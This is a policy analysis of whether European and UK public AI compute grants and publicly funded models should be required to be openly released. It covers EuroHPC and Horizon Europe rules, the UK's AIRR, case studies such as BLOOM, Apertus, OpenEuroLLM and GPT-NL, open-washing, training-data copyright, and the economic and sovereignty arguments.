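# Should European and UK public AI compute grants and models require open release?

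## What do European and UK public funders require today?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which most universities and young companies cannot afford. European governments have responded by buying supercomputers and awarding free or subsidised time on them. These awards are called compute grants, and funders measure them in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The largest scheme is EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the European Union and participating states buy and share supercomputers. The United Kingdom has its own scheme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose machines include Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Governments also support particular models directly, through grants and prizes.

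Some funders ask only that recipients make good use of the computer in return for support, and let them sell what they produce. Others ask for a paper or report, so that people can learn from the work without getting the model. A funder can also require recipients to publish the model itself. The effect of this release requirement depends on which parts of the model it covers.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, documentation and as much of its training data as the law allows, under a licence that permits any use. An outsider who has only the weights can adapt a model but cannot check what went into it or retrain it from scratch.

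### The open-science duty on EuroHPC users

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) is the basic text for EuroHPC's machines and set up the joint undertaking in its present form until the end of 2033. The Union gets time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, up to 50% on the largest systems and 35% on mid-range ones, and the hosting states get the rest. EU conditions on the Union's time therefore cover at most half of the time on any machine.

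The Union's share of machine time is free for public-sector users, companies working on EU-funded research projects, and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) engaged in "private innovation". EU law defines SMEs as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. Companies that want the machines for ordinary commercial purposes pay market prices, and together they may use no more than 20% of the Union's time.

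Article 17(7) contains the condition closest to a release requirement. Users must adopt an "open science approach to disseminating knowledge gained" on the machines, in accordance with Article 14 of the regulation governing Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. SMEs doing private innovation are exempt.

This open-science duty requires users to share knowledge, which need not include a model's weights. A laboratory that trains a language model on a EuroHPC machine can disseminate knowledge by publishing a paper on the model's design, training and test results, without releasing the weights. The exemption covers the recipients with most reason to withhold their weights, small companies building a product. Read literally, the duty does apply to a large company that pays the full market price for computing time, which is odd. Article 18 sets specific conditions for paying customers,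 and perhaps those displace the duty, but the wording is unclear. The Council left the detailed open-science rules to EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating states sit.

### What Horizon Europe adds

Article 14 of the text that the European Union (2025) consolidated in December 2025 requires only open access to scientific publications and open access to research data, the latter on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". It promotes and encourages other open-science practices but does not require them.

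Model weights could arguably count as research data, since they are a file of numbers produced by a research project, and neither Article 14 nor Article 39, which governs how recipients carry out the duty, mentions weights. But this argument would do little to require release. Article 39(3) allows exceptions to open data for commercial exploitation, trade secrets, security and the Union's competitive interests, and a company with a valuable model could invoke several of them at once. *Open Science in Horizon Europe* (2022), a short official guide to the programme's rules, also lists open access to software, models, algorithms and workflows as recommended rather than mandatory. "Models" may refer to climate models as much as language models here, though the term is broad enough for both. The mandatory practices are open publications, management of research data, and providing information to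 validate a paper's conclusions. The validation duty is the most promising of the three for advocates of release, since a benchmark score is hard to check without the model, but it more naturally supports giving a reviewer access than offering a public download.

Horizon Europe's rules on exploitation can work against open release. Grant recipients own their results, must protect them where possible and justified, and must use their best efforts to exploit them, directly or through others. If the results are still unused after a period set in the grant agreement, recipients must normally use an online platform to find parties interested in exploiting them. They may grant an exclusive licence if their project partners waive their own access rights. Recipients must also disseminate results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property protection, security rules and "legitimate interests",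 and a partner can block a publication that would significantly harm its legitimate interests.

These duties coexist because they can attach to different things. The paper is public while the asset behind it remains the owner's to sell. A university group can satisfy both by posting its weights for anyone to use, and a company can satisfy both by publishing an article and charging for access to the model over the internet. If the company does so, EU institutions still have a right to free use for their own policy work, and in projects under the programme's civil-security strand so do the national authorities of member states, in both cases for non-commercial purposes only. The regulation gives the general public no such right. (A developer who receives nothing but machine time may not be a Horizon Europe grant recipient at all, in which case the exploitation duty does not apply and only the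 open-science duty does.)

These rules still allow a funder to require the release of model weights. Under Article 39, the Commission can add dissemination, exploitation and open-science obligations to a work programme, the document that sets the terms for a round of calls. For prizes, Article 43(4) requires organisers to include rules on communication and, where appropriate, on dissemination, ownership and licensing. The Commission could therefore write a release requirement into a Horizon Europe call without new legislation, so leaving one out is its choice.

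The open-science duty may also change after 2027, when Horizon Europe's budget ends. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which covers the programme for 2028–2034, would repeal the regulation that contains Article 14. EuroHPC is due to run six years past the end of the current budget, so its users' later obligations depend partly on negotiations over the new programme, which have little to do with AI.

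### The AI Factories

In 2024 member states added AI Factories, which are EuroHPC supercomputing centres with services for AI developers. The text on which they reached political agreement, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), limits time on the AI machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. Member states did not revise the openness rules; in Article 17 they rewrote the paragraph on the Union's share of time but left paragraph 7 unchanged.

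Applicants now choose among four tracks, three of them for industry. According to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from the LUMI supercomputing centre in Finland, the industry tracks are free for AI SMEs, including start-ups, and paid for other industrial users. The smallest industry track involves no competition, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The fourth track is for scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects, and the EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) requires expert peer review of every application.

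| Track | Intended users | Size or length of award | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | SMEs, start-ups and newcomers | Small; one to three months | First come, first served; access within two working days |
| Fast Lane | Industrial users familiar with supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Approval within four working days |
| Large Scale | Industrial users with larger models | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Evaluation after regular cut-off dates |
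| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Six months | Peer review on excellence, impact and implementation |

The industrial tracks receive up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of access time, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025), an industry body for AI, data and robotics.

The EuroHPC JU lists three general commitments for AI Factory users: to acknowledge the machines in related publications, to contribute to dissemination events, and to submit a report when the allocation ends. A company can meet all three and keep its model entirely private. EuroHPC JU's broader access page, *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, appears somewhat more demanding, since it offers time for "Open Science research", which it describes as making the results of the work available for open access. "Results" is a broader word than "knowledge" and could, at a stretch, include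 weights, but the commitments that follow on the page are the same three. EuroHPC also warns that conditions vary from call to call, so a particular call may require more.

In practice, the requirements depend on which track a developer applies through. A university team on the science track has to share what it learned, while a start-up on the Large Scale track, which may receive a far larger allocation, has to report to EuroHPC on how its project went.

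### Gigafactories and "open-frontier" models

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the regulation again in January 2026 to provide for AI gigafactories, which are much larger public-private computing sites that can take very large models from development through to everyday use. The Union may contribute up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more states must at least match its contribution. Access time is divided in proportion to funding. If the Union contributes its maximum and the states only match it, the private consortium keeps about two-thirds of the capacity, and conditions on public access time do not apply to that share.

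A new provision, Article 12b(11), allows EuroHPC to use the Union's time on AI Factories or gigafactories to give free access to projects developing "open-frontier AI models", chosen through an open competition across the Union. These models must be "made widely available" to public authorities across Europe and to European scientists and businesses. This is the closest EuroHPC's legislation comes to requiring release.

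It is harder to say how near, because the Council did not define "open". It named no licence and did not mention weights, code or training data. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, describes open-source models for the purposes of an exemption, but the Council did not use that description here. A developer who put the weights on a public website under a permissive licence would plainly comply. One who gave European universities and firms generous access to a model on its own servers could argue that it had also made the model widely available. The word "open" weakens that argument, and I think it defeats it if the word has its usual meaning among developers. Still, a funder who wants the weights released would do better to ask for them explicitly.

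The provision is also optional. EuroHPC "may" use its time this way; otherwise, the ordinary access conditions apply. Article 12b(15) lists what the Governing Board must ensure when it sets those conditions for gigafactories. Users must come from a member state or an associated country. Time is free for public bodies, for companies' work in EU-funded research, and for private innovation by SMEs and scale-ups. Union-funded research projects get reserved capacity. The list does not include a release duty, although the Board could add one.

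It is unclear whether the older open-science duty applies to gigafactory users. Article 17(7) concerns the supercomputers of the EuroHPC joint undertaking. If EuroHPC owns part of a gigafactory, that part arguably qualifies. But the Union may instead buy guaranteed time on a machine owned by someone else, in which case the argument for applying the duty looks weaker.

The 2026 amendment also created a smaller mismatch between Articles 16 and 17(7). Article 16 now lets "SMEs, start-ups and scale-ups" use EuroHPC's ordinary machines for private innovation, but the exemption from the open-science requirement in Article 17(7) still names only SMEs. This doesn't affect most start-ups, which are small enough to count as SMEs. But on the literal text, a scale-up that has outgrown the SME limits may use the machines for private innovation and must still take an open-science approach to what it learns.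 This result was probably unintended.

### Two competitions

The Commission has been more willing to ask for openness in competitions than in rules that apply to everyone. The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, a competition for European start-ups and SMEs, let each winner choose between releasing its model under a non-commercial licence and publishing its research findings. A model released under that licence would be open-weight at most, since a fully open model needs a licence that permits any use. Winners could keep their weights private by publishing their findings instead, so the competition invited them to release their models but did not require it.

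The successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is much bigger, and its public description includes no such alternative. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the challenge on 13 February 2026 and called for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It encouraged designs such as mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the network works on any given input. One winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for a year. In return, the Commission expected "open models" that would be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. This wording is very close to that of Article 12b(11) a month earlier.

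On 19 June the European Commission named the EUROPA consortium the winner. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes a group led by the Italian company Domyn, which will build a model covering all 24 official EU languages. The Commission's wording had changed from "open" to "open-source" since its earlier announcement, and it promised that the model would be "openly available". Neither announcement specifies a licence, a release date, or which parts of the model EUROPA must publish. "Open-source" naturally suggests that the weights will be downloadable, but the release of training data is much less certain. The consortium's actual obligations are in the contest rules and whatever agreement it signs.

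The industrial allotment is up to 30% of the Union's share, which is 35% to 50% of each machine, so it can reach roughly 10% to 15% of the total. The flagship award is 2.5% of "overall capacity". If that means the machines as a whole, then at those ceilings the tracks that require a report from small companies can take four to six times as much computing as the flagship, which requires an open model.

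The Commission presents the challenge as part of its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes AI use in industry and public services, and as a complement to the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which is largely about building computing infrastructure. In these plans, openness is a feature of selected European models but has not become a general condition for receiving computing time. OpenEuroLLM, a separate EU-funded project, fits this pattern because its aim from the start was to build open language models.

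### The United Kingdom

UK organisations can still apply for the Union's share of time on EuroHPC's older machines. But UK government policy centres on AIRR, and has mainly been concerned with how much computing the country has and who should steer its use. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, recommended expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and appointing programme directors to direct its time towards national priorities. It also proposed a new unit to maximise the UK's stake in the most advanced AI. The government's Compute Roadmap set out a plan for the expansion in July 2025. Neither document made publishing models a condition of AIRR time.

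Academic users have some obligations from other sources. Researchers with grants from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, must make the resulting articles free to read. As with Horizon Europe, this requirement covers the paper, so a research group can meet it without releasing any model weights.

The government has sought a different kind of return from start-ups. The Sovereign AI Unit, which grew out of Clifford's proposal, gives selected companies up to 1 million GPU-hours each on AIRR, enough to run about 114 GPUs continuously for a year. In some of these deals, the government obtained a right of first refusal on future investment, which lets it take up an investment opportunity before the company offers it to others. This may benefit taxpayers, but unlike a requirement to release the model openly, it gives the state a reason to want the company to hold something valuable.

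Open development gets much less compute. The Open-Source AI Builder Fund, announced in June 2026, provides 160,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 18 chips running for a year. That is less than a sixth of what a single company can receive through the Sovereign AI Unit.

No AIRR route is known to require open release. Individual award agreements could contain unpublished release requirements, and the Builder Fund may have stricter terms than its name indicates. Even without a requirement, a fund for open-source developers can get a good deal of openness by choosing people who already planned to publish. A start-up with investors to satisfy and a million GPU-hours to use cannot be expected to release its work voluntarily.

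## What have publicly supported models released, and with what results?

Most of these rules let a developer keep its model private, but many publicly supported developers have released theirs anyway. Some have published nearly everything needed to retrain the model, while others have released little beyond the weights. The Netherlands has paid for a model that users can get only by signing a licence.

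### BLOOM

BigScience, a research collaboration coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The compute grant was about a million GPU-hours, worth an estimated €3 million. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers.

BigScience published BLOOM's weights and code, documented the training data in detail, and gave researchers access to much of it. It released the model under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone use, alter or sell it except for listed purposes, such as giving medical advice or predicting for the police whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too. BLOOM is therefore not fully open, although BigScience showed more of its work than most developers do.

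Within a year of BLOOM's release, Meta's much smaller LLaMA models were beating it on English benchmarks. BLOOM remained useful for research longer. BigScience made an instruction-following version, BLOOMZ, which in August 2026 was still near the top of the European Open Source AI Index, a database where researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands track the openness of AI models.

### Lucie

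OpenLLM-France, a group led by the software company Linagora, built the 7-billion-parameter model Lucie with computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer and money from the French state's investment programme. The group published the training data and code, and released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits any use with few conditions.

In January 2025 Linagora also opened a public chatbot running on Lucie. Users soon posted its mistakes, including wrong answers to simple sums and a claim that cows lay eggs. Linagora took the chatbot down within days and admitted that it had launched too early. Lucie had received little of the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and Linagora had not made clear on the site that the chatbot was a research prototype.

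The episode is poor evidence against openness, because a closed model in the same state would have given the same answers. The weights stayed online after the chatbot closed, so researchers could go on testing them. The episode is better evidence against requiring a public demonstration by a fixed date, which is separate from requiring release of the weights.

### Apertus

In September 2025, the Swiss public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The universities trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. EPFL's *Apertus* lists the weights, copies of the model saved during training, the source code, and documentation of the datasets as available under a licence that allows commercial use. The team also published training datasets. Apertus is probably the clearest European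 example of a fully open model at this size.

The Swiss team trained its model on text from the open web, after going back through it to remove pages whose owners had objected to AI training. This left somewhat less data, but the model was still useful. The institutions have since released a new version, which EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes as one of the world's largest fully open language models.

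There is little evidence of use. The Swiss AI Initiative's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, showed about 8,200 downloads of the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5. That shows some interest but is a poor measure of adoption, because some downloads will be automated copies or quick tests, while a single download can serve thousands of people in a hospital or ministry.

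### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, just over half of it from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads the project, whose 20 partners are research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. The project promised "truly open" models, including their data, documentation and training code.

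Critics at the launch thought the consortium was too large for its budget. Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that about twenty organisations could match the focus of a small firm. André Martins of the translation company Unbabel, who had worked on EuroLLM, an earlier EU-funded project with almost the same name, urged the consortium to share expertise with existing teams rather than repeat their work.

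The budget also did not secure enough computing time. OpenEuroLLM (2025) did not announce a major award until December 2025, ten months into the project, when it received over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. That is at least ten times the maximum that the UK's Sovereign AI Unit gives a single company. Even so, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič said that computing time for the final models was still a significant challenge. By then the project had released datasets and small reference models of 2 billion parameters, which researchers use as baselines, and it hoped to publish an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer.

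OpenEuroLLM released its model, Prelude 9B, in early December 2026. *Prelude 9B* lists the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, logs, test results and training data, all under Apache 2.0, though the consortium was still preparing the data from the last phase of training. In *Prelude 9B*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this fuller release a real advantage over weights alone for companies that have to check where a model's data came from.

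Prelude is not yet much use to the general public. It is a base model, which continues a text but cannot hold a conversation, and the consortium has not trained it to refuse harmful requests. An assistant version is due within weeks. About 80% of the training mix is English, mathematics and code, which seems a lot for a project about European languages, though good text in the smaller languages is scarce. In the consortium's own tests, Prelude was among the strongest of the open models compared on multilingual benchmarks, and in English it was broadly competitive with fully open models of similar size. It is too new for there to be evidence of adoption.

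The critics were partly right. After 22 months, the project has one mid-sized base model and a 32-billion-parameter model at an early stage. The late award of computing time must explain some of the delay, but it is hard to say how much the number of partners contributed. The consortium has kept most of its promises on openness.

### GPT-NL

The Dutch government has put €13.5 million into GPT-NL. The applied research organisation TNO is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. TNO's *GPT-NL* commits the project to publishing its source code but offers the weights only under a controlled licence. Researchers can get a free licence, and commercial users pay.

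Public funding pushed GPT-NL away from open release. The subsidy conditions require the project to recover its running costs through charges, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). Maria Drabczyk and Alek Tarkowski, who interviewed developers for *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026), report that the project also assumes Dutch competition law forbids it to put a publicly funded model on the market for free. Other governments have funded free models, so this reading of the law is not shared across Europe.

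Another reason TNO gives for control is that knowing who has the model lets it tell users about changes, for example after a data owner withdraws material. It could not do this reliably if anyone were free to download and copy the weights.

The terms with data owners also depend on the licence. GPT-NL was trained only on text that was in the public domain, openly licensed or covered by an agreement, including the archives of most major Dutch news publishers. The publishers receive nothing up front, but they and the other contributors share half of the net licence revenue and have a say in the model's future through a Content Board. If TNO gave the weights away for any use, there would be little or no revenue to share. A release requirement would have forced the state to pay the publishers in advance or do without their archives.

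The GPT-NL project has published the openly licensed part of its training data, under a licence that requires only attribution. The model was still in closed testing in June 2026, with a wider launch planned for the second half of the year. Five pilots began in February, and each involved project partners or had funding from the interior ministry. One tests whether GPT-NL improves a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use.

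GPT-NL's early performance figures are poor. In June 2026 Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the forensic institute's part of the project, analysed results that TNO had published in a technical document. On each of four Dutch-language measures, at least two of three comparison models beat GPT-NL, and on factual knowledge it scored barely above guessing. *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), by the digital-policy think tank Open Future, adds a smaller model, Apertus-8B, which beat GPT-NL on all four measures. Open Future blames the decision to avoid most web text, but acknowledges that the models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The scores are provisional because they predate the final training stage. GPT-NL's managers say they are aiming at specialised uses and do not mean to rival the largest models.

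### Other European and UK models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, while fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to shape the model for a task such as answering questions. Blankvoort (2026) notes in *Assessing data transparency* that developers often publish only the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Public support | Parts released | Licence |
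|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | Horizon Europe grant | Weights and fine-tuning data; pretraining data described only | Apache 2.0 |
| Teuken-7B (Germany) | About €15 million from the economics ministry | Weights; no full training data or training code | Apache 2.0 for the commercial version |
| Poro 34B (Finland) | Time on the LUMI supercomputer | Weights and intermediate checkpoints | Apache 2.0 |
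| GPT-SW3 (Sweden) | Grants from the state innovation agency | Weights, at first only for approved users | A modified RAIL |
| Salamandra-7B (Spain) | National and EU recovery funds; time on MareNostrum 5 | Weights and training scripts | Apache 2.0 |
| Minerva-7B (Italy) | EU recovery funds; time on Leonardo | Weights; list of the public datasets used | Apache 2.0 |
| TildeOpen-30B (Latvia) | 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI | Weights | CC BY 4.0, which requires attribution |

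All seven developers released weights, most under licences with hardly any restrictions. The two Nordic developers differ most. AI Sweden, the national AI centre, first vetted applicants for GPT-SW3 and later published it with limits on use, while the Finnish team released checkpoints of Poro during training. In Germany, a new consortium, SOOFI, has taken over from the Teuken project. Sanders (2026), in *Kort*, reported the release of the consortium's Soofi S 30B-A3B model in July 2026.

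Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that Slovenia's research and innovation act requires the team behind GAMS, a family of Slovene language models, to make publicly funded technology open source. The team is committed to publishing its models' parameters and code, which it also considers a moral obligation.

TildeOpen came out of the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, released the model's weights under a more permissive licence than the non-commercial one the rules offered. The other three winners, Unbabel, Lingua Custodia (now Dragon LLM) and Multiverse Computing, have also published weights for some of their models, but it is less clear which of these, if any, were built using the prize's computing time. For instance, Unbabel helped build EuroLLM, which had its own EuroHPC award.

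In the UK, the best-known open releases are scientific. MACE, a family of models from a Cambridge-led group, predicts the forces between atoms, which helps researchers simulate new materials. The group has published the code and weights, but the licences vary. The general materials model, MACE-MP-0, is free for any use, while MACE-OFF, for organic molecules, is for non-commercial academic work only. OpenBind, a project based at the Diamond Light Source research facility, received up to £8 million from the government in 2025 to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. It aims to collect 500,000 measurements over five years. Its main product is an open dataset that developers elsewhere can use to train their own models.

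### Open-washing

Developers often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights, a practice critics call open-washing. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) proposed checking such claims against 14 criteria, each scored as open (one point), partly open (half a point) or closed (no points). The European Open Source AI Index grew out of this work. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), argue that people should ask how open a model is and in what respects.

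Apertus and Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, both use the Apache 2.0 licence but differ widely in how open they are. Their entries in the European Open Source AI Index have twelve criteria in common. In September 2025 the index found that Apertus offered its pretraining data, fine-tuning data, base weights, final weights and training code, along with documentation for the code, hardware, model and datasets. It lacked only a preprint (a paper published before peer review) and a peer-reviewed paper. Under the 2024 points rule, Apertus scores about 10 out of 12, or 11 with the technical report its team has since published.

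European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records both sets of weights, the licence, and a model card mainly about how to run the model. Its reviewers found no training data, training code, hardware description or paper. The same arithmetic gives about 3.5 out of 12. (These totals are a rough reading of the index's written notes, and its official scores may differ.)

The totals are only a rough guide, since a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the final weights. A city council that wants to run a model on its own servers gets what it needs from Mistral and may not care about the points Mistral lost. Liesenfeld (2025) accepts that Mistral's release fills a gap for powerful European models and helps organisations keep their data local. But he objects that nobody can properly evaluate a model or test its legal compliance without documented training data, and that calling models without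 this documentation open source draws attention away from projects like Apertus.

Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025) examined Teuken, a publicly funded model that its developers had promoted as open source. They could download the weights but found neither the full training data nor the training code. Links to some of the listed sources were dead, and others led to pages that required a university account. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce the model, and they saw little reason to choose it over other open-weight models that performed better. If the German ministry had required "an open-source model" without listing the parts to be released, Teuken's developers could have claimed to comply.

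### Why training data is the hardest part to publish

A developer owns its code and can usually license its weights as it likes, but most of its training text belongs to other people. Two exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive let developers copy such text for analysis. Article 3 covers research organisations doing scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 covers anyone, for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. Neither exception clearly allows a developer to republish the text afterwards.

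Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed people from seven projects, including OpenEuroLLM, SOOFI and GPT-NL, and found that a condition in favour of openness can make data harder to share. Digital Europe funding requires results that businesses can use. Several projects reasoned that a model open to commercial use might not count as scientific research, so they switched from Article 3 of the EU copyright directive, which covers scientific research, to Article 4. Article 4 required them to find and honour opt-outs, which have no standard format. One interviewee said that filtering out objections written in ordinary prose would use a significant part of the project's computing budget. Article 4 also does not let developers keep their copies after the analysis, and it has no provision for letting others verify the results. Article 3 mentions verification, but lawyers told one project that the clause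 was too weak to justify publishing data.

The study is small, and its authors favour looser rules for public-interest AI. It is also inconsistent in places. It reports that all but one of the projects relying on these exceptions had moved to Article 4, but describes both OpenEuroLLM and GAMS as relying on Article 3. The uncertainty it describes is still expensive. HPLT, a research project that prepares web text for training, spent €6 million producing 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages. It is unclear whether HPLT may share this text, so other researchers may have to repeat the work.

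Developers have dealt with copyright limits on publishing training data in three ways, each with a drawback. Pleias trains only on openly licensed text, which it can publish in full, and accepts that its models will be less capable. GPT-NL got access to newspaper archives by agreeing not to release them, and plans to publish only metadata about them. OpenEuroLLM and Apertus train on web text and publish datasets derived from it, which is better for outside researchers but leaves some legal risk. OpenEuroLLM can license its own selection of data under Apache 2.0, but it cannot license the underlying pages on behalf of everyone who wrote them.

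A funder that demands all the training data may therefore be asking for data the recipient has no right to share. Drabczyk and Tarkowski want the EU to create a legal right to share data for scientific research. Until it does, a recipient can more safely publish its code, a full list of its sources and the filters it applied. Publishing these would have answered many of the complaints about Teuken.

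## Does the public gain more from open release or from letting firms keep their models?

In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets, called for an international public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the laboratory have at least 100,000 AI chips and train open-source models. The petition drew 3,627 signatures, but openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as never submitted. The think tank Open Future, in *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), presented the plan as an alternative to the pause in AI research that another open letter had just demanded.

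In *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) argue that governments should treat AI as public infrastructure. They define "public AI" as systems that anyone can use, that serve public goals, and that the public has real control over. They call open source "non-negotiable" for the flagship models that the EU wants to train at AI Factories and gigafactories.

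Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and more than 40 other organisations asked for less in *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), which urged European leaders to reserve public computing capacity and funding for open-source AI. This would not require anyone to publish anything, which may be why Mistral could sign even though it sells closed models as well as publishing open ones.

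*Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026) comes closest to proposing a general release requirement. Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla writing for an institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris, wants every AI model project that seeks EU funding to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. That definition requires developers to release the weights, code and a detailed description of the training data, but not the data itself.

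### Paying twice

The Free Software Foundation Europe has campaigned since 2017 under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!". It argues that taxpayers who have paid for software should not have to pay again to use it. Tarkowski and Sieker make a similar point about AI. They warn that the EU's Apply AI Strategy, with over €1 billion of planned investment, could mainly subsidise private firms.

But taxpayers often pay for only a small part of a model. BLOOM's computing time cost roughly €3 per GPU-hour, which is only a rough guide to today's prices. At that rate, the 50,000 GPU-hours available on EuroHPC's Fast Lane are worth about €150,000, or a year's pay for one or two engineers. A start-up would reasonably think its main product was a lot to give up in return. OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU-hours would be worth about €30 million, on top of its public grant, so the public has a much stronger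 claim to that model.

Governments can also get a return in other ways, such as by taxing a successful company or by securing a right to invest in it, as the UK has done in some deals. Tarkowski and Sieker themselves mention majority public stakes as one possible form of public control. There seems to be no study comparing what a government earns from such stakes with what the public gains from open models. The comparison would be hard to make because most of the benefit of a free model is not recorded in any accounts.

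A free licence for public bodies would keep ministries from paying twice for a model, without requiring the firm to publish the weights. The case for publishing them therefore depends mostly on what people outside those bodies could do with them.

### Models that scientists can inspect

Schuhmann and colleagues argued that researchers need to see a model's training data to understand what it has learned, and that they cannot see it if they can only query the model through a company's interface. This is true almost by definition. A company can also change or withdraw a model during an experiment.

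However, a developer can give researchers access without releasing the model to everyone, as GPT-NL plans to do with its free research licences. Vetting takes time and tends to exclude people outside recognised institutions, but it protects the developer's sales. Even if developers published everything, most models would not be reproducible in practice, since very few laboratories have enough computing time to repeat the training.

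The scientific argument for open release is strongest for models built by universities, which usually have little revenue to protect. It also supports releasing data and documentation at least as much as releasing weights.

### Many users for one model

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a government that pays for one can benefit thousands of organisations. Schuhmann and colleagues expected small companies and public bodies to adapt shared models while keeping control of their own data. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of government-appointed experts, adds in *AI* (2024) that sharing saves energy because fewer developers have to train their own models. It also cites Wright and colleagues (2023), who found that countries contributing more to open-source software produce more and better start-ups. That finding supports open release, but it concerns ordinary software,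 which is much cheaper to run than a large AI model.

There is also some direct evidence from AI that developers will build on open models in large numbers if the models are good enough. Baker reports that on 14 July 2026 the six most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were all open models from Chinese firms. Over the previous year Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, however. The larger Apertus 1.5 has had only about 8,200 downloads, which suggests that openness alone does not attract developers.

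The same figures support the main objection, that publishing a model helps foreign competitors as much as European ones. Europeans benefit from China's open models without paying for them, and Chinese and American firms could do the same with Europe's. Linux, a free operating system started by a student in Finland in 1991, likewise became the basis of Google's Android and of much of Amazon's and Meta's early infrastructure. According to Tarkowski and Sieker, three American companies hold over 65% of the European cloud market. If a European open model became popular, those companies would probably earn much of the money from running it.

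But a European hospital can use a model just as well when a foreign firm also has a copy. The developer loses any head start it had, and the size of that loss depends on the model. If a general-purpose model is no better than those Chinese firms give away, its developer has no head start to lose. A model for reading a particular kind of medical scan, however, might be a company's whole business.

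### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The Mozilla letter argues that "closed systems create dependency, open systems create capacity." Tarkowski and Sieker cite an estimate that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83% of which goes to American providers. By June 2025 developers had trained 33 models at or above the scale of GPT-4, and only two, both from Mistral, were European.

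Baker notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds and lifted the controls within weeks. A hospital that has a model's weights on its own server can keep using the model during such a suspension.

That protection does not depend on the model being European, since nobody can switch off a Chinese model after a hospital has downloaded it. Baker replies that using someone else's weights doesn't teach Europeans how to build or steer the next version, and that China may restrict access to its models too. These are good reasons to fund European developers, but a closed European model on European servers would also protect its users from decisions made in Washington or Beijing. It would not protect them if the company raised its prices, closed or sold itself to a foreign buyer. Neither kind of model would remove Europe's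 dependence on American chips, and Tarkowski and Sieker accept that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic.

### The French compromise

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission considered most of these arguments and declined to choose between open and closed models, writing that being in favour of openness "does not mean opposing closed models". It recommended a strategy to support open AI internationally, which it costed at €0. Its recommendation on computing power had a budget of €1 billion over five years and included a tax credit for companies that rent computing power. Companies would have to use a data centre in France to qualify, but they would not have to publish anything.

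The commission was cautious about direct support for open models. It wanted public money to go to components that need little capital or that private companies would not build, such as versions of models adapted to rare languages. But it wanted public supercomputers in France to remain free for public and private users who contribute to open research.

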